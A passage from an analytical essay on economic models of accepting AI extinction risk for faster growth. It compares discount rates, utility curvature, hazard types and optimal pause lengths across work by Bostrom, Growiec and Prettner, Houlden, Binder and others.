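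As ρ approaches zero, the acceptable chance approaches 1 − g0/g1, no matter when the danger comes. With 30% growth this is 94%, the same as for an immediate risk. A planner who barely discounts the future gives almost no weight to 50 good years before extinction compared with an endless future.

Growiec and Prettner find no such reversal with γ = 1.5. For 30% growth, the acceptable chance of later extinction falls from 3.3% at ρ = 5% to 1.2% at ρ = 3% and 0.08% at ρ = 0.2%. With γ = 2, the planner refuses because the 0.003% immediate risk alone is more than it would accept.

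### A constant danger with no end

AI might also remain dangerous for as long as it exists. Suppose it adds a constant hazard rate of h. Such a hazard works like extra discounting, and only the future with AI contains it, so the planner discounts that future at ρ + h and the future without AI at ρ. With logarithmic utility, the planner is indifferent when

v/(ρ + h) + g1/(ρ + h)² = v/ρ + g0/ρ²

This is a quadratic equation in 1/(ρ + h). With v = 6 and growth of 10% instead of 2%, its solutions are:

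| Discount rate (ρ) | Largest acceptable hazard per year (h) | Average time until extinction | h/ρ | Chance of extinction within 1/ρ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.99% | 101 years | 0.20 | 18% |
| 2% | 0.75% | 133 years | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.55% | 180 years | 0.55 | 43% |
| 0.2% | 0.19% | 518 years | 0.97 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 926 years | 1.08 | 66% |

A more patient planner accepts a smaller ongoing hazard but a larger one-off risk. Under the duration rule, a small hazard h reduces the value of the future by roughly h times its duration, and duration increases roughly in proportion to 1/ρ. The benefit of faster growth does not grow as fast, because 10% growth makes the future at most five times as valuable as 2% growth does.

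The ratio h/ρ rises, however, because the acceptable hazard falls more slowly than the discount rate. The inverse of the discount rate, 1/ρ, can be read as the planner's horizon, the period that matters most to them. A planner with ρ = 5% has a horizon of 20 years and accepts an 18% chance of extinction within it. One with ρ = 0.1% has a horizon of 1,000 years and accepts a 66% chance. The more patient planner therefore accepts less danger in any one year but more over their whole horizon.

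This tolerance still disappears as the discount rate approaches zero. A planner who did not discount at all would refuse any endless hazard, even for growth of 10% a year, because the hazard eventually ends humanity, while the future without AI goes on forever.

The result changes if the danger ends, and more patient planners then accept a higher yearly hazard. Suppose the AI is dangerous for 50 years, after which humanity is safe and keeps growing at 10%. The acceptable yearly hazard is 1.1% at ρ = 5%, 1.3% at 2%, 1.6% at 1% and 2.5% at 0.2%. The most patient of these planners accepts a total risk of 72% over the 50 years.

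So the direction depends on both the delay and whether humanity has a chance of outliving the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure this chance by adding up the hazard rate over all future years. If the sum is X, the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X), which is above zero only if X is finite. A hazard of 1% a year for 50 years, then zero, adds up to 0.5 and leaves a 61% chance. A hazard that starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years never reaches zero, but it adds up to about 0.72 and leaves a 49% chance. If the hazard stays at 1% a year, the sum is infinite and the chance is zero.

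A lasting danger may also weaken the incentive to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* is named after this effect. People who recognise a higher extinction risk discount the future more, and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. With constant wellbeing and ρ = 1%, lowering the hazard from 0.1% to zero is worth about nine years of present wellbeing, while lowering it from 1% to 0.9% is worth less than three. The paradox applies to small reductions like these, since removing the whole 1% hazard would be worth 50 years, far more than removing the whole 0.1%.

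### A danger that grows with the economy

Faster growth could make the world more dangerous through pollution, new weapons or people's loss of purpose in an automated world. A society that controlled its own technology could respond by spending more on safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Growiec and Prettner examine what happens if an AI with fixed goals is in charge and never increases safety spending. They link the hazard rate to consumption C, measured as a multiple of subsistence, in two ways.

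In the first version, the hazard rate is ε × ln C. When consumption grows at a constant rate, the hazard rises by the same amount every year and has no upper limit. With 30% growth and logarithmic utility, an impatient planner (ρ = 5%) accepts an ε of at most 0.0012, and a patient planner (ρ = 0.2%) accepts at most 0.00006. Today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, so at these limits the impatient planner accepts a hazard that starts at 1.2% a year and reaches 3% after 50 years, while the patient planner accepts one that rises from 0.07% to 0.17%.

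Growiec and Prettner call the discount rate "a double-edged sword" here because a higher rate reduces the weight of both the later danger and the later benefits. But in every logarithmic case where they find a positive ε, the effect on the danger is stronger, so greater patience lowers the acceptable ε.

This follows from an unusual feature of the first version, in which each year's hazard is ε times that year's wellbeing because Growiec and Prettner's logarithmic utility is also ln C. Since extinction is eventually certain, the expected hazards over all years add up to 1, and expected total wellbeing is 1/ε, whatever the growth rate. Faster growth only delivers the same expected wellbeing in fewer years, which is valuable only to a planner who discounts the future.

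In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case of γ = 1.5, 30% growth and ρ = 3%, the planner should accept this kind of danger only if it is very small. Under their assumptions, the limit is an ε of about 0.000004, or a hazard that starts at roughly 0.004% a year. Some danger must be acceptable because fast growth without any danger is better than slow growth. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the planner should never accept it is therefore slightly too strong, though they allow, in the note to their results, for values too small for their numerical method to find.

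In the second version, the hazard rate rises with consumption towards a ceiling m:

hazard rate = m × (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1)))

The constant ζ sets how quickly the hazard approaches its ceiling. For 30% growth and logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable ceiling is 2.0% a year at ρ = 5%, 1.7% at 3%, 1.1% at 1% and 0.4% at 0.2%. The equation for a constant hazard, with Growiec and Prettner's values for growth and v, gives similar limits of 1.8%, 1.6%, 1.0% and 0.4%. The hazard's gradual rise makes little difference because, at 30% growth, the hazard comes close to its ceiling within about five years.

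Both versions assume that nobody ever corrects the AI. Growiec and Prettner expect a corrigible AI to take the growing danger into account and reduce it, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner does. If the danger then fell fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of outliving it, patience could again make the gamble more attractive.

### Four kinds of danger for the same planner

The table below compares the limits for a single planner with logarithmic utility and v = 6, who chooses between 2% growth without AI and 10% growth with it. At the second discount rate, the planner is more willing than at the first to accept an immediate risk or a danger that ends after 50 years, but less willing to accept certain extinction at a later date or a danger that never ends.

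| What the planner will accept at most | ρ = 2% | ρ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate one-off risk | 36% | 71% |
| Yearly hazard for 50 years, then safety | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Certain extinction, at the earliest | in 77 years | in 476 years |
| Yearly hazard that never ends | 0.75% | 0.19% |

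## When it is possible to wait

The earlier cutoffs compare acting now with never acting. A planner may also be able to wait while researchers make the technology safer, so that the one-off risk δ(t) falls over time. Acting now can then be a mistake even when it is better than never acting, because acting in five years may be better still.

Patience affects the best date to take the risk in two opposing ways. Patient people mind a delay less, but they also care more about the long future that anyone who dies during the delay will miss.

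### The stopping condition

Suppose people have wellbeing of q0 a year before the launch and q1 a year after a successful one, and success lowers their death rate from m0 to m1. Mortality now enters the calculation separately, so ρ covers only pure time preference. For someone alive today, a launch at date t is worth

V(t) = q0 × [1 − e^(−(ρ+m0)t)]/(ρ + m0) + e^(−(ρ+m0)t) × [1 − δ(t)] × q1/(ρ + m1)

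The first part is the value of ordinary life until the launch. The second is the value of life after success, q1/(ρ + m1), reduced by discounting, the risk of failure and the chance of dying before the launch.

Waiting a little longer raises V(t) as long as

−δ′ > (ρ + m0)(1 − δ) − (q0/q1)(ρ + m1)

Here −δ′ is the yearly fall in the risk. The first term on the right is the value lost by postponing success for a year, during which some people die. The second is the value people gain by waiting, a year of ordinary life that a failed launch cannot take from them. Both are fractions of the value of success.

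Take a current risk of 20% and the lifespans that Bostrom assumes, 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The table shows how many percentage points the risk must fall in a year to make that year's wait worthwhile:

| Discount rate (ρ) | Life after success equally good | 1.25 times as good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
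| 1% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 3% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Each extra percentage point of ρ changes the required fall by (1 − δ) − q0/q1 percentage points. If life after success is no better than life now, this number is negative, so impatient people will wait for smaller improvements in safety. Success then only adds years at the end of life, which they care little about, and they mainly want to avoid dying soon. If life after success is much better, the benefit starts on the day of the launch, and impatient people want it sooner.

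A more impatient decision-maker gives more weight to whichever choice offers the better near future. That choice changes when q1/q0 equals 1/(1 − δ), which is 1.25 at a risk of 20%. At this ratio, launching does not change expected wellbeing in the coming year, because an 80% chance of a life 1.25 times as good has the same expected value as the certainty of ordinary life.

### Bostrom's best launch dates

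Bostrom assumes that people can launch superintelligence whenever they like and that safety work cuts the risk by a constant proportion every year. Write s for this proportional rate, so that −δ′ = sδ. The stopping condition then says to wait until the risk has fallen to

δ = [ρ + m0 − (q0/q1)(ρ + m1)]/(ρ + m0 + s)

This matches the threshold in Bostrom's appendix on the quality of life. When q1 = q0, the threshold simplifies to (m0 − m1)/(ρ + m0 + s), which matches the best launch date in his appendix on discounting. One intermediate line in that appendix has the wrong sign in an exponent, but the final formula is correct.

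The option to wait greatly lowers the risk that people should accept today. Without discounting, people facing Bostrom's choice between now and never should accept any risk below 97%. If they can wait while safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should launch only once it is down to 19%. At ρ = 3%, the option to wait lowers the limit from 44% to 15%.

Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress, including these:

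| Initial risk | Yearly cut in the risk | No discounting | ρ = 3% | ρ = 3%, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | no delay |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 1% | no delay | 29 years | no delay |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |
| 50% | none | no delay | never launch | no delay |

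Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly and little when it improves quickly, because then nobody has to wait long. Nearly everyone now alive would die before a 76-year delay ended, so the best choice for an impatient person in the model is in effect to live out an ordinary life, and only the few who survive that long would take the risk.

Bostrom finds that discounting always delays the launch if success only lengthens life, but can hasten it if success also makes life much better. He doesn't say how much better. From the formula for the threshold, the effect reverses when

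q1/q0 = 1 + (m0 − m1)/s

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, impatience shortens the wait once life after success is more than 23% better. At 1% a year, life has to be more than 3.4 times as good, and at 0.1% a year, more than 25 times. So in the row with an 80% risk, impatience lengthens the wait when life becomes twice as good, from 13 years without discounting to 27 years at ρ = 3%. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising ρ from 0 to 5% lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 12.5 years if life gets no better. If life gets ten times better, the same increase shortens the best wait from 9.1 to 2.4 years.

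Some risks are too high to take immediately, however good life after success might be. As q1 grows without limit, the threshold approaches (ρ + m0)/(ρ + m0 + s), which is 34% with ρ = 3% and the risk falling by 10% a year. With these values, someone facing a 50% risk should wait even if life after success would be infinitely good, because waiting improves the chance of getting it.

The best launch date also depends on age. Bostrom points out that old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch, since they are less likely to survive a delay. At a 20% risk, with no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life, someone with 60 years left should wait if the risk is falling by at least 1.3 percentage points a year, while someone with 10 years left should wait only if it is falling by about 8 points a year.

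### A pause once the system exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, developers have already built AGI, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that.

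With ρ = 3% and life twice as good after success, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 50% and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Both pauses end exactly when progress slows down, which makes the choice of discount rate less important. For the 50% risk, the stopping condition gives the same 1.3-year pause at every discount rate from 0 to 5%.

Bostrom concludes that people should move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully. This advice depends on the early burst of safety progress, for which he has no measurements, and on the pause working as intended. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving development to less careful countries or by letting computing power build up until progress resumes at a more dangerous speed.

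Patience matters much more if people stop dying while they wait. Suppose ordinary medicine lowers the death rate to the level that superintelligence would have achieved, so that m0 = m1 = m. The stopping condition becomes

−δ′ > (ρ + m)(1 − δ − q0/q1)

When launch can be delayed, a lower rate of time preference (ρ) always favours waiting, provided that launching is better than never launching. If the risk is 20% and life would be twice as good after success, the risk has to fall by 0.9 percentage points a year to justify waiting at ρ = 3%, but by only 0.02 points without discounting. Bostrom finds the same pattern in the scenario above. For an initial risk of 80%, lower mortality lengthens the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years at ρ = 3%. With the same lower mortality, the best pause is 34 years at ρ = 1.5%.

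All these dates assume that people discount at a constant rate and keep to their plan. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that people often discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future, like a swimmer who means to swim but won't get into the cold water. Such people might plan to launch in five years, put it off when the day came, and do the same five years later.

### Houlden's model of a pause

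In Houlden's extension of Jones's model, success makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives. The economy grows at 30% a year while the AI runs, and at 2% during a pause or after society switches the AI off. The AI carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction if society starts it immediately, and each year of pause reduces that risk by about 10% or 20%. The planner chooses how long to pause and how long to run the AI.

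Houlden's original results suggested that a pause was rarely worthwhile. In August 2025 he added a notice that his code had found local optima, which are better than similar choices but not necessarily better than all choices. He reported that with new code, the optimal pause is longer than zero in some additional cases.

Solving the model again with v = 6 and a 10% yearly reduction gives these best pauses:

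| Discount rate (ρ) | Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) | Bounded utility (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 3% | 12 years | 9 years |
| 2% | 19 years | 14 years |
| 1% | 31 years | 24 years |

More patient planners pause for longer in both columns, as Houlden also found. They lose little by getting rich a decade later and gain a lot from a safer start. Curvature affects the length of the pause less than it affected the one-off cutoffs. A planner with γ = 2 gains less from growth, but also runs the AI for only a few years, so there is less danger for a pause to reduce.

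Houlden also tested a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5% or 10%. He found that it raises the value of the future by up to 3.27%, but only when curvature (γ) is low. However, the equations used for the table also give a small gain at γ = 2.

Impatience shortens the wait in Houlden's model but lengthens it in Bostrom's simplest model, because the two models assume different benefits. In Houlden's model the benefit is faster growth, which arrives within a few years, so an impatient planner wants it soon. Bostrom's model assumes a longer life. That benefit comes decades from now, when people would otherwise have died, so an impatient person sees little reason to risk the years immediately ahead.

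Bostrom and Houlden also treat death during the wait differently. Bostrom considers only people alive today, who die at 2.5% a year until the launch, and this loss remains however patient they are. Houlden's planner has a constant population, so the only loss from waiting is that people get richer later, and this loss becomes small as ρ falls.

The disagreement mostly disappears once success improves life as well as lengthening it. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a 23% improvement is enough for more patient people to wait longer in Bostrom's model too. Anyone who expects advanced AI to make people many times richer probably expects an improvement at least that large, unless wellbeing is already close to its maximum. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, for example, wellbeing can rise by at most a sixth, which is less than the 23% needed.

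### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless. He objects that the model counts only people alive today, and almost only their wellbeing, although many of them care what happens to humanity after they die. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom does not discuss.

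Haggstrom is especially troubled that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in the model even at a 95% risk of extinction. Bostrom's tables contain this result for the case where safety never improves and people don't discount the future. In the same case with ρ = 3%, it is optimal never to launch. The result therefore holds only for people who hardly discount the future, and most people don't seem to plan their lives that way.

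Other critics have raised the possibility of outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The stopping condition can include this, and the concern for humanity's survival that Haggstrom describes, by setting the value of failure as far below zero as success is above it. At a 20% risk, with no discounting and life after success only as good as before, waiting is then justified if the risk falls by at least 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with 1.9 when failure is worth zero. Impatience now delays the launch unless life after success is at least 1.67 times as good as before, so the objection changes the effect of patience as well as the best launch date.

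Bostrom replied to critics that the person-affecting view may be only one part of a more plausible view of ethics, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments already care far more about their present citizens than about all possible future people. When critics objected that medicine could lengthen lives without superintelligence, he answered that such progress would be a good reason to wait longer, as his calculations with lower mortality show.

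These are fair replies to anyone who reads the paper as a recommendation. Haggstrom anticipates this defence and calls it a "motte-and-bailey tactic", in which an author lets a bold claim circulate and retreats to a modest one when challenged. But Bostrom does state that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. In the section on distribution, he also considers people's concern for their families. He expects concern for grandchildren, which favours a later launch, to be roughly cancelled out by concern for grandparents, which favours an earlier one. This does not answer Haggstrom's point about people who are not yet born, since they do not need a quick launch to escape old age.

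### Waiting for the sake of future people

Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) leaves out personal mortality and compares the risk of launching AGI with the background risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

To derive the rule, let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity, and suppose a successful launch removes it. Humanity then survives both dangers with probability e^(−ht) × [1 − δ(t)]. This is highest when the chance of a safe launch, 1 − δ, is growing at the proportional rate h:

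−δ′/(1 − δ) = h

With an annual extinction risk (h) of 0.1% and a launch risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile if the launch risk falls by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. That is less than a twentieth of the annual fall Bostrom's model requires, because humanity is much less likely to go extinct in a given year than a person is to die.

Binder's rule is the stopping condition with no discounting, h in place of m0, and a prize so large that the years before the launch hardly count. A planner who discounts replaces h with ρ + h. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The planner should wait 29 years if ρ = 0 and seven years if ρ = 1%, and should launch at once if ρ = 3%. A more patient planner always waits longer here, because the prize improves life by a factor far greater than 1/(1 − δ). If success instead left wellbeing unchanged and only made humanity safer,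 the planner with ρ = 3% would refuse the 20% risk altogether.

In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted all future people equally and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling the stars. Each year of delay wastes resources that could have supported enormous numbers of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it.

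If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years takes up 1% of it. This arithmetic depends heavily on not discounting the future. Suppose a delay lowers the launch risk from 20% to 19%. With discounting, the longest delay worth accepting is about 12 years at ρ = 0.1%, 15 months at 1% and five months at 3%.

The argument for waiting ten million years to gain one percentage point of safety also assumes that humanity would face almost no other danger during the delay. With no discounting but a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the longest worthwhile delay is again only about 12 years, because a constant extinction risk has the same effect as a discount rate.

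The 2003 and 2026 papers reach nearly opposite conclusions without discounting. If only people alive today count, waiting is justified when the risk falls by almost two percentage points a year, but a fall of a ten-millionth of a percentage point a year is enough if everyone who might live over the next billion years counts. Even with ρ set to zero, how long to wait therefore depends on whose lives are counted.

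### Learning whether the technology is dangerous

The discussion so far has assumed that the planner knows the risk exactly. In practice, one purpose of waiting is to learn how large the risk is. Houlden suggests that learning could make a pause more valuable than it is in his model, since extinction can't be reversed if the AI turns out to be dangerous.

Bostrom adds safety tests to his model. The initial risk could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely, and people run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system that is very likely to kill everyone usually fails, but it is hard to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. People follow a rule that depends on the test results instead of choosing a launch date in advance.

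Testing lengthens the average pause in some scenarios and shortens it in others. In one scenario, it raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it cuts the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15% to 17%, because people no longer hold back systems that keep passing their tests.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a productive but possibly harmful technology when people learn about the harm over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, and that faster growth can warrant slower adoption if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

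A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of being harmful, and people can find out by waiting five years. If it is harmless, it brings a benefit that grows at the rate g, whether or not anyone has adopted it yet. If it is harmful and people have already adopted it, they suffer a permanent loss of the same size that grows at the same rate. With linear utility (γ = 0), waiting is better when

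0.9 × [1 − e^(−5(ρ − g))] < 0.1

The left side is the expected share of the benefits that people give up by waiting, and the right side is the expected loss they avoid. At ρ = 5% and g = 2%, the left side is 0.125, so people should adopt at once. If g rises to 4%, the left side falls to 0.044, and they should wait. Faster growth moves most of the benefits and the damage into the distant future, so the first five years matter less. ρ and g enter the condition only as the difference ρ − g, so raising growth by two percentage points has the same effect as lowering the discount rate by two.

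The result holds only if the damage grows with the technology. If the yearly loss stayed the same however productive the technology became, faster growth would only increase the benefits forgone by waiting. Extinction is closer to the case of growing damage, since it destroys whatever the economy would have produced.

The effect of growth also depends on the curvature of utility. If the technology adds or removes a small fixed percentage of consumption, growth no longer affects the decision under logarithmic utility, and faster growth makes waiting less attractive when γ is above 1. A lower ρ favours waiting in all of these cases.

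## Where the discount rate comes from and whose rate decides

With logarithmic utility and growth of 10% instead of 2%, lowering ρ from 10% to almost zero raises the acceptable one-off risk from 11% to almost 80%. Nobody can observe ρ directly. It is the sum of several parts, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which parts to include.

### One set of facts, several rates

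Suppose that pure time preference is 1% a year, that 1% of people die each year, that births add 1.5%, and that causes unrelated to AI have a 0.1% yearly chance of ending humanity. The cutoffs below are for growth of 10% instead of 2%, with v = 6:

| Whose wellbeing counts | What goes into ρ | ρ | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | time preference + deaths + extinction | 2.1% | 35% | 5.0% |
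| A genetic line | the same, minus half the births | 1.35% | 44% | 4.1% |
| Everyone, as a yearly average | time preference + extinction | 1.1% | 48% | 3.7% |
| A family line, or everyone added up | time preference + deaths + extinction − births | 0.6% | 59% | 2.5% |

The genetic line comes from *The Paradox of Doom*, where Growiec and Prettner also look at discounting in evolutionary terms. A death removes a whole genome, but a birth passes on slightly less than half of one, so births don't fully make up for deaths even when the population is constant. The share depends on the age at which people have children, but the table uses one half.

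The bottom row assumes that the population grows by 0.5% a year forever. If growth stopped after a century, the planner's rate would be 0.6% until then and 1.1% afterward. Only pure time preference and the extinction hazard appear in every row.

### Whether later wellbeing should count for less

In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek trace the modern debate to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" but kept it in his formulas because people do discount the future and their preferences help set interest rates. His own view may have been less strict, since he wrote elsewhere that the cooling of the world was so far off that its discounted present value was almost nothing.

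Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change for the British government followed the strict view. Its discount rate of 0.1% a year makes no allowance for impatience and reflects only the chance that humanity will go extinct. Though low for a discount rate, this is a high extinction risk, adding up to almost 10% over a century. Beard and Kaczmarek note that at this rate people would be more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash.

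Beard and Kaczmarek defend a positive rate of pure time preference. One of their reasons, which they take from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, is that kinship may give people alive today more reason to care about the next generation, who are their children, than about distant descendants. They also want the rate to reflect a concern for equality, since later generations will probably be richer and so have a weaker claim on help from the present.

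The equality argument has a problem when the choice itself changes how fast people get richer. Suppose the planner sets ρ at 1% plus a quarter of the growth rate. Then ρ is 1.5% in the future with 2% growth and 3.5% in the future with 10% growth. With logarithmic utility, the planner would value the fast-growing future about half as much as the slow one, and would turn down faster growth even if it carried no risk. Concern for equality may justify giving less weight to further gains as people get richer, but it should not make those gains count as losses.

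Beard and Kaczmarek also conclude that a preference for present wellbeing probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk. The models support this conclusion if utility is logarithmic, because a higher ρ then lowers the risk the planner accepts. At γ = 2, the models contradict it over most of the range of ρ that economists defend, because raising ρ from 0.1% to 4% increases the risk the planner accepts.

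### Discounting wellbeing and discounting goods

A person can have no pure time preference and still prefer $100 now to $100 in 50 years, because they expect to be richer by then and to need the money less. Economists combine the two reasons in a formula named after Ramsey:

r = pure time preference + γ × g

Here r is the discount rate for goods and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If time preference (ρ) is 0.5%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, wellbeing is discounted at 0.5% a year and goods at 2.5%. The models apply ρ to wellbeing. Replacing it with r would count the effect of growth twice, because the utility function already makes extra consumption worth less to richer people.

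The economist William Nordhaus, Stern's best-known critic, thinks the numbers in the formula should reproduce how much people save and what their investments earn. His 2007 climate model used a time preference of 1.5% and γ = 2, which at 2% growth gives a return of 5.5%. A government that acted on Stern's much lower rate would ask people to save far more than they choose to.

That is a reasonable way to judge an ordinary investment, whose costs and benefits are both goods. It is not enough for a gamble with extinction, because the market return fixes only the sum of the two terms. With 2% growth, a return of 5.5% also fits time preference of 3.5% with γ = 1, or 0.5% with γ = 2.5. If ρ contains nothing but time preference, the three combinations give these cutoffs for 10% growth:

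- 26% with γ = 1 and ρ = 3.5%
- 4.3% with γ = 2 and ρ = 1.5%
- 1.1% with γ = 2.5 and ρ = 0.5%

Evidence on γ could narrow this down, but the two sides also disagree about what γ measures. Nordhaus described it as aversion to inequality between generations. Beard and Kaczmarek report that Stern and the economist Chris Taylor replied that anyone who accepts γ = 3 on those grounds should also favour enormous transfers between people alive now. At γ = 3, an extra dollar is worth 5³, or 125, times as much to someone who consumes a fifth as much as a richer person. Transferring money from the richer person to the poorer one would then be worthwhile even if 99% of it were lost in the transfer.

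### Official rates

The discount rates that governments publish for public projects are rates for goods. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) breaks down the 3.5% that the UK Treasury had long used: 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with γ = 1) and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Health projects had a rate of 1.5%, on the argument that the growth term does not apply to them. So even before the recent changes, the UK's nearest equivalent of ρ was 1.5%. With logarithmic utility, mistakenly using 3.5% for ρ gives a cutoff of 26% instead of 42%.

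The UK later lowered the headline rate to 3% in the autumn 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. Freeman and Groom reach 3% by adding a 1% allowance for project risk to a risk-free rate of 2%. For the risk-free rate, they keep time preference at 0.5%, raise γ to 1.25, lower expected growth to 1.5% and subtract 0.5% for rare economic disasters. This gives 1.875%, which they round up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules.

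The risk of catastrophe added 1% to the old rate, while the risk of disasters lowers the new one by 0.5%. The signs differ because disasters leave survivors, and people who have become poor put a high value on whatever earlier generations saved for them. The risk of a deep slump is therefore a reason to save more, but savings are wasted if a catastrophe kills everyone or destroys the project's benefits.

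Neither rate is meant for a choice about extinction. Freeman and Groom advise against relying too heavily on a standard rate for projects large enough to change the whole economy, or for effects more than 125 years away. They want analysts to calculate the change in wellbeing directly, as the models of the gamble do.

In 2023, the Biden administration replaced US discount rates of 3% for consumption and 7% for investment with a single rate of 2%, but President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 rules, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reinstated those rules in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) sets separate rates through December 2026, but they do not apply to regulation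 or to the costs and benefits of public investment.

### Measured rates

People in experiments discount the future far more steeply than governments do. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2022 review by Matousek and two co-authors, which found a mean discount rate of about 33% a year. At that rate, something ten years away has 4% of the weight it would have today. Participants were less patient about health than about money, and the estimates varied greatly with the setting. Macroeconomic models usually discount at about 5%, which fits economy-wide interest rates and saving. Growiec and Prettner take the gap as a sign that individual time preferences may not simply add up to a national one.

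If each of these rates were the whole of ρ, the cutoffs for 10% growth would be:

| Source of the rate | ρ | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of experiments | 33% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Macroeconomic models | 5% | 20% | 5.7% |
| Nordhaus's time preference | 1.5% | 42% | 4.3% |
| UK time preference | 0.5% | 62% | 2.2% |
| Stern's allowance for extinction | 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% |

At 33%, curvature hardly matters, because the planner looks only a few years ahead and people will not be much richer by then. But the experimental figure is a poor guide to public decisions, because it comes largely from people choosing between rewards for themselves, many of whom give extra weight to getting something immediately. Without it, the rates still range from 0.1% to 5%, mostly because of disagreements about ethics and method that better measurements would not resolve.

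### When fear of extinction raises the discount rate

The extinction part of ρ depends on what people believe, since nobody has ever observed a human extinction. Growiec and Prettner argue that politicians now act as if the risk were close to zero. If people came to accept that it was higher, they would become more impatient and have less motive to prevent extinction, which is the paradox of doom. The neglected danger could then grow and make people even more impatient. Growiec and Prettner see one way out of this cycle. People may support a measure if they are convinced that it will lower the risk, because they can then expect a longer future.

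This result is theoretical, and Growiec and Prettner do not measure whether people who start to fear extinction become more impatient. The result also holds only if extinction could happen at any time. If people in the model know the date of extinction, they discount the years before it only for their personal risk of dying, however near the date is.

Pessimism about nuclear war or pandemics can make a planner more careful with AI, even though it makes the same planner less willing to spend money on preventing a pandemic. For example, a planner might have time preference of 1% and logarithmic utility, and believe that other dangers have a 0.1% yearly chance of ending humanity. This planner's ρ is 1.1%, and the planner accepts a one-off risk of up to 48% for 10% growth. If the planner comes to believe that the yearly danger is 1%, ρ rises to 2% and the cutoff falls to 36%.

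With γ = 2, the same change of belief raises the cutoff from 3.7% to 4.9%. In this case, pessimism weakens the motives to prevent other disasters and to refuse the gamble.

### Hazards that do not belong in the discount rate

Both results assume that AI leaves the other dangers as they are. If a successful AI removed them, only the future without AI would contain the hazard, and the cutoffs would look very different:

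| Believed extinction risk per year | γ = 1, AI leaves it unchanged | γ = 1, AI removes it | γ = 2, AI leaves it unchanged | γ = 2, AI removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 48% | 56% | 3.7% | 13% |
| 1% | 36% | 78% | 4.9% | 53% |

With logarithmic utility, greater pessimism now makes the planner more willing to gamble. The opposite mistake, which is just as serious, is to include a danger that AI itself creates in ρ for both futures. If that danger is a permanent 1% a year, the cutoff again comes out at 36%. If the planner instead discounts only the future with AI for the danger, that future is worth 550 and the future without AI is worth 800, so the planner should refuse even if the launch itself carried no risk.

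*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo, 2019) gives two conditions for including a possible event in the discount rate. The event's probability must not depend on anything in the model, and once the event has happened, the rest of the future must have the same value whichever option people chose. Mintz-Woo's example of an event that fails the second condition is a plague unrelated to the climate. Climate policy does not affect the plague's probability, but may affect how many people there are for it to kill.

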